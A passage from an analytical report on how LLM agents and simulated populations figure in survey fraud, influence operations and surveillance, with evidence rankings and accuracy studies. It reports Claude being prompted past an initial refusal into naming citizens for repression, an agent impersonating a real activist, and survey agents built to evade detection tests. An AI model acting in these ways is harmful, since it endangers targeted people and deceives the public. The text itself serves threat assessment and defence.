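Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that these obstacles are the main issue, because completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from checking the results. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

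*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on who is right. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that separated people from agents. Only 2.4% of these people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% at Prolific to 41.0% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

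Six agents designed by independent experts who had not seen the tests each failed at least one test every time. So did autonomous agents that used an improved version of Westwood's instructions. The tests never detected a seventh agent, whose designer knew them in full. But that agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money.

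That is reassuring about fraud for profit, but a political attacker does not need to profit. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324. The main obstacles are learning which tests a survey uses and getting enough false members into its sample. These obstacles support Rothschild and colleagues' view of well-managed panels, while the 41% failure rate supports Westwood's concern about loosely managed ones. A separate analysis, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found no such infiltration yet. Two of its authors work for Prolific, although an outside researcher called the work rigorous.

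Synthetic respondents can distort a survey even when nobody intends it. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, note that people who have agents answer surveys for them mostly want to earn a few dollars with less work. An agent can produce a fluent opinion of a product, such as a shampoo, without any experience of it. In the survey by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, Mechanical Turk participants gave an average rating of 2.33 for how ethical it is to have AI complete surveys. When the researchers removed suspect responses, the average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from that of in-person participants. Officials who rely on a contaminated survey could cut a service its users value, because synthetic answers would dilute those of the real users.

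### Moving agents onto real platforms

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to shape public opinion or political outcomes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how LLM agents could run one. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

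Simulations such as Smallville already have much of what a swarm of AI-controlled accounts would need. In a swarm, the software that carries out the agents' actions would post their text to a real platform instead of an imaginary one. The operator would also need a supply of accounts that pass the platform's checks, the computing power to run the agents, and an audience that pays attention.

Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about fabricated consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and give more weight to voices that appear independent. A swarm could post the same claim in many communities, in each community's own style, so that people across political lines appeared to agree. It could also overwhelm a journalist or politician with abuse that seemed to come from thousands of separate people, which would not require an accurate model of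 the public.

Simulated audiences are less useful to an operator once a swarm is active. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms may run millions of small tests on real users and spread whichever versions work. Live reactions would then correct a simulation's mistakes, so its inaccuracy would matter less. Before launch, a simulation would still let the operator rehearse without alerting the platform.

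The article reports no experiment with a complete swarm and presents the harms as conditional on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. As a reason for caution about the effects, it cites the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could reduce. But cheaper posts would not make an operation more effective if they kept reaching the same small audience.

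Schroeder and colleagues also recommend simulation as a defence. Researchers would release agents into a synthetic copy of a social network, record the traces they leave, and use those traces to improve the software that detects swarms. The copy would need a realistic network structure, posting rhythm and recommendation system. A swarm's operator could practise on the same copy, so whoever builds it would have to decide who gets access.

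## Documented uses in influence operations and political campaigns

Influence operations already use language models to write posts, sort people into groups and impersonate individuals. There is much less evidence that their operators have rehearsed them on simulated audiences. It matters whether a model stood in for the audience, played a persona in front of real people or only wrote content. It also matters whether the evidence shows a plan, a deployment or an effect, because some of the most ambitious descriptions come from sales material.

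Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what users ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations and a series of surveillance operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these as its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. The company often sees an operation while the operators are still building it, but cannot see what happens to the content after it leaves the platform.

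Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from 1 to 6. Content confined to one community on one platform scores 1, content that reaches several communities on several platforms scores 3, and content that breaks into mainstream media scores 4. A high score means that many people could have seen the content, but the scale doesn't measure whether it changed their minds.

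### GoLaxy's plan to simulate audiences

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a special adviser at Vanderbilt University, received a link to a cache of files in Mandarin. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI company that began as an offshoot of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, made the files public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, GoLaxy denied everything when *The New York Times* asked for comment, and a section on its government relationships disappeared from its website around the same time.

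Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, analysed all 399 pages of the leaked documents. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises its findings. GoLaxy's database on Taiwan held profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident. It also linked each political party to its founders, its leaders and its "attitude toward China". For Hong Kong, GoLaxy claimed to have identified about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders among 180,000 real Twitter users.

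Reports differ on how many Americans were profiled. The Record describes dossiers on 2,000 public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The Online Citizen describes a dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to early 2023, and more than 4,000 political figures. The count of 117 members may be a misreading of "117th Congress".

One project outline in the files describes a plan for something close to a social simulation. GoLaxy proposed to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences and to generate at least 100 virtual personas. These would converse in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, commonly known as Taiwanese, across ten scripted scenarios. GoLaxy may have wanted a test audience for its messages, or fake accounts that resembled the people it was trying to influence. The personas were also supposed to use photographs,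 audio and video, which only fake accounts would need.

According to the files, GoLaxy's clients include the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Taiwan Affairs Office, a commission of the Central Military Commission, and Unit 61716, which oversees the Chinese military's psychological operations against Taiwan. The client list does not show which product each client bought. Defense One (2025) notes that direct government control of GoLaxy has not been publicly confirmed.

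The evidence of deployment is mixed. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, GoLaxy "apparently deployed" sophisticated campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Doublethink Lab confidently attributes four social media accounts to the company, partly because GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that the accounts in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing.

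Four accounts are far fewer than the hundreds that GoLaxy described in its pitch to the Academy's leaders. The company also admitted in the files that it struggled to build convincing accounts in large numbers. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that GoLaxy planned to simulate audiences and deployed an early set of fake accounts, but none of these analyses reports a measured effect on public opinion.

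### Predicting and profiling dissidents

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines a leak from a second company, Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Minutes and progress reports show that its researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing. The researchers wanted to profile individuals deemed "harmful" and predict what each would do next, and with whom.

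Geedge's work is closer to the rehearsal of repression than anything in the GoLaxy files, although it aimed to make predictions about individuals rather than compare a population's reactions to different measures. The leak documents a research goal. Benson and Goldstein say the systems' current capabilities are unclear and suspect that the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hope.

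In 2024 the researchers discussed a shortage of graphics processors and moved towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores known links between people, places and events. Benson and Goldstein connect the change to US export controls and argue for stricter ones. The timing fits their explanation but does not prove it. Geedge has also exported surveillance systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, and such systems collect the data that a predictive model would need.

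Other security services have used commercial models on people they were already watching. In one case reported by Anthropic, a police academy student in China asked Claude, the company's model, for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and specified measures against them, such as coercive questioning, close monitoring or stopping them before they could file a petition. Anthropic does not report whether the police acted on the guidance.

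An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse the connections in 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In both cases, a model profiled real people for a security service. The users didn't need a simulation because they already had records of what their targets had said and done.

### Dividing voters into audiences

The most detailed case of election targeting in Anthropic's report concerns Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a platform for political operations. The operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on divisions over race, religion and royalty. The system drew on census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse.

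Such a system describes the population P but does not estimate how P would respond to an intervention x. A campaign would still have to guess which message suited each constituency, or test the messages on real voters. The profiles would become a simulation if the operators added a language model that answered as a typical voter from each constituency, but Anthropic does not report that they did.

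The platform was in use, and Anthropic rated it Category Two because it found no sign that the content had spread to authentic communities. The operators' dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, which came from the operators' own software. The operators also requested one million artificial views for the sitting prime minister. They pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

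A surveillance project in the Persian Gulf came closer to generating a simulated population. Anthropic attributes it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting on its behalf. The operators gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating. The resulting briefings, written in the style of an Arabic government report, broke down sentiment by nationality and recommended counter-narratives.

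The same operators had Claude write posts in four languages for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts and suspected that the operators were stockpiling them for later use. It also describes the account names as part of a "synthetic training corpus" divided by population segment, so the operators may have wanted some of the posts as training data for their classifier.

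On either reading, a language model was producing the speech of different sections of a population, which is one part of social simulation. A full simulation would also have involved showing those invented people a message and recording their reactions. Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor went on to infiltrate private groups or compromise devices, both of which are listed as services in a leaked S2T brochure.

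### Agents that talked to real people

Two of Anthropic's cases go beyond profiles and prepared posts to live conversation. The clearest imitation of a real person was in an influence operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. An operator told a shared AI agent to clone an activist's Telegram account and copy the activist's style from about 8,400 posts. The operator then told the agent, in Persian, that it was now that person, and had it discuss politics with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved.

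The Iranian network supplied nearly 300 times as many posts as the models in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* had for each user. The cloned account also let the network pose as a source the recipients already trusted.

The network also collected posts from more than 500 channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It built psychological profiles of dozens of individuals from 51,944 archived messages. Modelling an audience from real conversations in this way could help the operators tailor later messages. It also put the people profiled at risk, because Iran's security services could use a leak to identify people to question.

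The case is strong evidence of deployment but weak evidence that the operation influenced anyone. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and could not confirm how much genuine engagement its accounts attracted. It reports that the agent sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, but does not say whether they believed it.

The operator of a China-based operation, who did not know Arabic, sought to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also role-played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and fit with the target's psychology.

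That check resembles testing a message on a simulated person before sending it, but the model was playing an adviser rather than the recipient, and one adviser's opinion is not an estimate of how a population would respond. Anthropic describes recruitment attempts, including offers of payment, but no confirmed recruits. Claude refused some requests, including requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas at scale.

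### Invented people and AI-written posts

Most operations used the model for much simpler tasks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write short comments and create images for fake accounts on X. One group claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Its members also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. Human operators used these personas as disguises, and nothing in the case suggests that the personas acted on their own.

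The same group used ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports. In one of them, it proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook through ordinary posts and paid advertisements. An operator who can test on real users has less need for a simulated audience. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI was reporting on a campaign that had also targeted it, since some of the accounts had made false claims about the company.

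OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation in which the language model had a still smaller role. Operators in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that linked to the institute's website. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

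Two further campaigns, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", reached larger audiences. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that in "Dark Clark", Russian operatives ran a front called the Social Research Center and recruited people in Latin America who apparently believed they were doing honest research. The operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers.

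OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6, the first time it had reported campaigns it considers high-impact, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, which shows an effect on journalists and officials but not that the public believed the claims. OpenAI concluded that the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that this revealed information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

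Reach seems to depend heavily on who distributes the content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example from a Russian network called Rybar, in which one prompt produced seven tweets and six different accounts each posted one. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets are too few to establish the pattern, but Anthropic similarly found that genuine reach was widest where state media carried the content. One such operation broadcast pro-Russian material every day on a radio station in the Central African Republic and reached Category Four.

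These cases suggest that simulations are less useful to such campaigns than a persuasive account of them might imply. The smaller accounts would have reached few people even with a better-tested message, while the large outlets reached a big audience with ordinary text. It remains doubtful whether any of these campaigns changed opinions, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) makes the same point about AI-assisted influence operations in general.

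### Swarms, and what the reports could miss

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed fake personas. They expect operations that combine people and AI to appear before fully autonomous ones, with people providing local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms while models provide volume and translation.

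An Iranian opposition network used a shared agent platform that had long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing every session, but a committee approved the output and managers reviewed it. A pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh was more automated in one respect, since its software generated fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. But one person ran the operation, and Anthropic describes no agents that adapted to readers or to each other.

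Rehearsal on simulated people is harder to detect than a large swarm, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened. A large swarm would have to act on public platforms, where outsiders could look for it, while a simulation can run privately. Its prompts can also look like ordinary market research, such as a question about how a retired teacher feels about electricity prices.

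An operator can also avoid monitoring by AI companies by running an open-weight model locally. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with a status report to polish, which suggests that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI would also not have seen any test on a simulated Japanese public that was run on a local model.

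### Campaigns, polling companies and government buyers

A political campaign can lawfully test its messages on synthetic voters, just as it can hold a focus group. Aaru, a New York company founded in 2024, sells simulated populations to businesses and has had political campaigns as customers. Its agents stand in for the audience, so this is a much clearer use of simulation than anything in the threat reports. The immediate dispute is whether the agents' answers are accurate enough to use. Another concern is that voters who received a message would not know how the campaign had chosen it.

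Campaigns can also put an agent in direct contact with voters. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to talk with voters by phone. Ashley had a deliberately robotic voice and disclosed that it was an AI. Text messages lack this vocal cue, so a voter who receives an undisclosed AI text may think a volunteer wrote it. The Iranian network's conversations were more seriously deceptive because the agent claimed to be a specific person the recipients knew.

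Outsiders would find it hard to measure either practice in the 2026 US midterm elections. Federal campaigns must report whom they pay and for what purpose, but a payment for "research" or "polling" does not show whether the respondents were people. It also does not show whether the campaign used the answers to explain a policy more clearly or to find the most effective way to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting.

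Some companies serve both ordinary clients and covert political ones. In Kenya, an operator had Claude produce batches of exactly 50 tweets that imitated spontaneous support for the government, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic rated the pro-government campaign Category One. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news websites and changed their political positions, apparently to suit whoever was paying. In both cases the model wrote content for invented people, with little sign of a real audience.

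Governments are large buyers of a related product, software that monitors what people post online. In China, a 2016 directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to public anger online. Ohlberg describes how police, propaganda departments, courts, hospitals and universities then began routinely buying software to monitor posts about themselves. Procurement records document these purchases, but the software detects public reactions after they have begun, whereas a simulation would forecast them.

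None of these sources shows a government buying a simulated population, though GoLaxy's client list comes closest. Ohlberg notes that military and intelligence units seldom publish details of what they buy, so the most concerning uses are also the hardest to check.

### The cases by strength of evidence

The table ranks the uses in the second column by how well the evidence establishes them, starting with the best supported. The ranking does not reflect how much harm each use could do.

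| Case | What the model did | Plan, deployment or effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian and Iranian false fronts | Wrote content for human-run fronts and invented journalists | Deployment; fact-checks and official denials followed some Russian claims | Strong: OpenAI saw the prompts and found published material |
| Iranian opposition network | Imitated a real activist in live conversations | Deployment; effect unknown | Strong, but from one company |
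| Malaysian election platform | Helped profile voters and run fake accounts | Deployment; no sign of spread to real communities | Strong for the platform; its view counts are unverified |
| Gulf surveillance pilot | Sorted real users and wrote posts for invented ones | Pilot | Moderate: Anthropic saw the work, but the purpose of the invented users is uncertain |
| GoLaxy's fake accounts | Produced content for personas | Early deployment; effect unknown | Moderate: leaked files and four attributed accounts; the company denies the allegations |
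| Synthetic voters for campaigns | Simulated an audience | Commercial service; effect on campaigns unknown | Moderate for the service, weak for how campaigns use it |
| Geedge's behavioural forecasts | Combined data to predict individuals' actions | Research goal | Moderate for the goal, weak for any working system |
| GoLaxy's simulated audiences | Would have imitated the target population | Plan | Moderate for the plan, none for its use |
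| Fully autonomous swarm | Would have run a whole operation | No clear case at scale | None so far |

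## How accurate simulations are and how much they add for a malicious user

Nobody has yet documented an influence operation that tested its messages on a simulated audience. How much operators would gain from this depends on how accurate the simulation is and what alternatives they have.

Validity is how closely a simulation's results match what the people it models would do, and it depends on what the simulation is used for. The simulator in the vaccination example doubled every effect, so it was valid for choosing a message but not for deciding how much to spend on it.

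Uplift is how much more a malicious user can achieve with a tool than with the best alternative already available. Let V(x) be the real value of an intervention x to the user, which is the sum Σ p(b | P, x) · U(b) from the earlier formula, calculated with the true probabilities. Then

uplift = V(x chosen with the simulation) − V(x chosen with the best alternative)

A simulation with no validity is no better than guessing, so its uplift is zero or negative. A perfectly valid simulation also gives no uplift if a cheap poll would have led the user to the same choice. The formula leaves out the money and time a simulation saves and the value of secrecy, which can matter to an attacker even when the choice is the same.

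### Copies of individuals

Park and colleagues' interviews with 1,052 US adults provide the strongest evidence that a model can imitate particular people. To judge the results against people's own consistency, the researchers asked participants the same survey questions again two weeks later. The new answers matched the old ones only 79.5% of the time.

An earlier version of the study, from 2024, became known for a score of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this was a normalised figure:

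normalised accuracy = match between simulation and person ÷ match between the person's own answers two weeks apart

The 85% figure was therefore not the share of answers the simulation got right. The current version of the study, by Park and colleagues, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports raw accuracy. The last column below divides each score by 79.5%.

| Source of the answers | Match with participants' answers | Normalised |
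|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller open-weight model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

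Normalising makes weak methods look better than they are. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, and personas built from demographics, the cheapest and most common kind, barely improve on that. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) had already reported that such personas fail to capture individuals, and Park and colleagues reproduced the problem. Their demographic simulations agreed with a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but with the person they were meant to represent only 61% of the time. Simulations that used the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

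A manipulator would therefore need rich data about each target. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Less material might be enough, though, because accuracy fell only to 67.1% when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

Interview and survey answers did not help to predict how people handled money in five economic games with real payments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with those answers, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 for a forecast that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choice that earns the most. Someone could learn officials' opinions from such a simulation and still misjudge which of them would take a bribe.

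Five of the researchers have a financial interest in the method. Three co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, another holds shares in it, and the fifth co-founded a similar company. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Predicting what will change people's answers

A manipulator usually cares more about what would change people's opinions than about what they think now. The best evidence on whether language models can predict such changes comes from the 70 survey experiments in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which cover 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) gives the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects as 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect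 linear match. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same correlation for a slightly different set of 476 effects, so revising the archive did not change the result.

GPT-4 tends to exaggerate effects. Its predictions had a calibration slope of 0.56, where 1 would mean that the predicted sizes were right on average.

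Models are worse at predicting interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, than at predicting main effects. For example, a warning might work only if it comes from a trusted source. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Matching messages to audiences depends on interactions, so a simulation is likely to be better at finding a message that works on average than at tailoring one to each group.

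Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both their participants and the simulations. The simulations built from interviews and survey answers exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those built from demographic data by 8.2. The simulated and real effects still correlated at 0.92, although five experiments are too few to give that figure much weight. In one experiment, the demographic simulations produced a clear positive effect, but the real effect was close to zero and not statistically significant, so a campaign that relied on them would have adopted a tactic with little or no effect.

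Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that give realistic answers also predict treatment effects well. They used an experiment where 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. They had three language models simulate each participant and compared the results with ordinary regressions fitted to human data. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the regressions' (23 to 24). Their predictions of the messages' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions' (4.3 to 4.4).

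Making simulated answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, the simulated answers moved closer to the real ones, but the error in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine cases. For climate-friendly actions, one model's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of nine cases. A user without real experimental results could not have known which prompt to choose.

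Li and Ji used small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so current models may do better. Their result still undermines the common company practice of validating synthetic respondents against an existing survey and then selling forecasts of how people will react to something new.

### Opinion polls and elections

Researchers can use elections to test simulations against a result nobody knows in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test in 14 competitive US Senate races. The company's researchers created 1,000 personas for each state, adjusted them to match the 2024 election result and current party identification, and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how each persona would vote. They fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared them with the preliminary results.

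| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The error in the first row is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. It includes both the bias shared by all the forecasts and the scatter around that bias. Removing the shared bias leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. An operator who only wanted to know which races were closer than others would therefore lose less accuracy by using the simulation instead of polls than the first-row figures suggest.

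Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in this outcome, and 14 races are a small sample. But it finalized the forecasts before the vote, and the polls also did badly, which makes the comparison fairly credible. The synthetic forecasts also depended on human responses, because the researchers used a survey of real people to set the share of each party's supporters.

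The forecasts were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Campaigns put much of their effort into persuading or mobilising these groups, so this is where accurate forecasts would help them most.

### Too little variety

Simulated people resemble one another too closely. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers from simulations based on demographics had 70% of the spread of real answers, and using interview and survey answers raised this to 87%. The simulations also overstated the link between attitudes and ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in those that used interview and survey answers.

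*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A further chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Verasight, by contrast, found that its Senate forecasts got the direction of most divides right but understated their size. A user therefore cannot apply a standard correction and needs some answers from real people to find out whether a given simulation exaggerates or understates differences.

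Richer data can also narrow the differences in accuracy between groups. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups shrank from 7.9 points with demographic data to 5.2 with interview and survey answers. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently the real participants answered.

When a simulation makes the members of a group too similar, a manipulator can't use it to find those who differ from the majority. If nearly all simulated rural voters reject a policy, the manipulator can't learn from the simulation that a fifth of real rural voters might accept it, or what would persuade them.

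Accuracy also depends on language and country. For *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) trained a small open-weight model to imitate X users who replied to politicians. They compared its replies with the real ones using BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases that runs from 0 to 1. Training raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. The researchers had nearly 18 million English replies before filtering and 185,000 German ones. They modelled only the most active users, so the results provide little evidence about people who seldom post.

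Simulations are also less accurate on new material, even in English. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on slightly reworded versions of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings matched human ratings less well after the rewording, though the size of the drop varied between models. A propagandist testing a newly invented story would also be giving the model unfamiliar text.

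### Simulated societies

Evidence is weakest for simulations in which agents interact. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how researchers check such systems. Many studies rely on face validity (whether the behaviour looks right to an observer) or on measures only loosely connected to the mechanism under study. They suggest that language models may have worsened the long-standing problem of validation. The models are opaque and their output varies from run to run. Their training text also includes social science papers, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may be a published finding that the model learned in training.

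*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, a position paper from March 2026, argues that convincing role-play is poor evidence of realistic decisions, because an agent can stay in character while following a decision process unlike any human's. The paper also objects to treating society as a set of conversations, because ranking algorithms, prices, voting rules and police enforcement determine what people see and can do. If a simulation leaves these out, a researcher can represent a change in enforcement only as a prompt instruction, and may find an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

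Small design choices can also determine a simulation's outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ferrara (2026) changed the format of the personas and the framing of the instructions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused this shift in one leading model moved the rate by only one point in another, so testing one model's robustness does not establish that another model is robust.

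Some difficulties would remain even with better language models. In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell imagine rebuilding a classic model of how a new product spreads, in which each step often stands for a year. A conversation between LLM agents covers only minutes, so the modeller must either simulate a year of talk, most of it trivial, or let one conversation stand for all of it. Adding rules to keep the agents on the subject would stop their decisions from emerging freely, which was the reason for using a language model.

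These weaknesses affect some misuses more than others. An attacker who wants to find influential people in a network, or to predict how a crackdown would spread anger through a city, needs a simulation that accurately reproduces how people influence each other. Someone testing slogans needs only the separate reactions of individual respondents, and there is better evidence that models simulate these accurately.

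### Whether an inaccurate simulation is harmless

Inaccurate simulations can still be dangerous because some misuses don't require accuracy. A fake poll needs only plausible answers, and a leader can cite a wrong forecast to justify a harsh policy. Inaccuracy is more of an obstacle to misuses that depend on prediction, such as choosing the most manipulative message, but even then, a simulation considered inaccurate may be accurate enough for an attacker.

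Suppose a campaign has n drafts of a message. Their real effects vary with a standard deviation σ, and the simulated effects correlate with the real ones at r. If both follow a normal distribution, the draft that scores best in the simulation will on average beat a randomly chosen draft by

expected gain = r × σ × k(n)

where k(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 drafts and 2.51 for 100. Doubling every predicted effect leaves r unchanged, so it does not reduce the gain.

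| Correlation with real effects | Gain from 10 drafts | Gain from 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect) | 1.54σ | 2.51σ |
| 0.85 | 1.31σ | 2.13σ |
| 0.40 | 0.62σ | 1.00σ |

Using a poor simulation to choose from 100 drafts gives nearly two-thirds as much improvement over a random choice as using a perfect forecast to choose from 10. A language model can write and test the extra drafts cheaply, so testing more drafts can partly make up for low accuracy.

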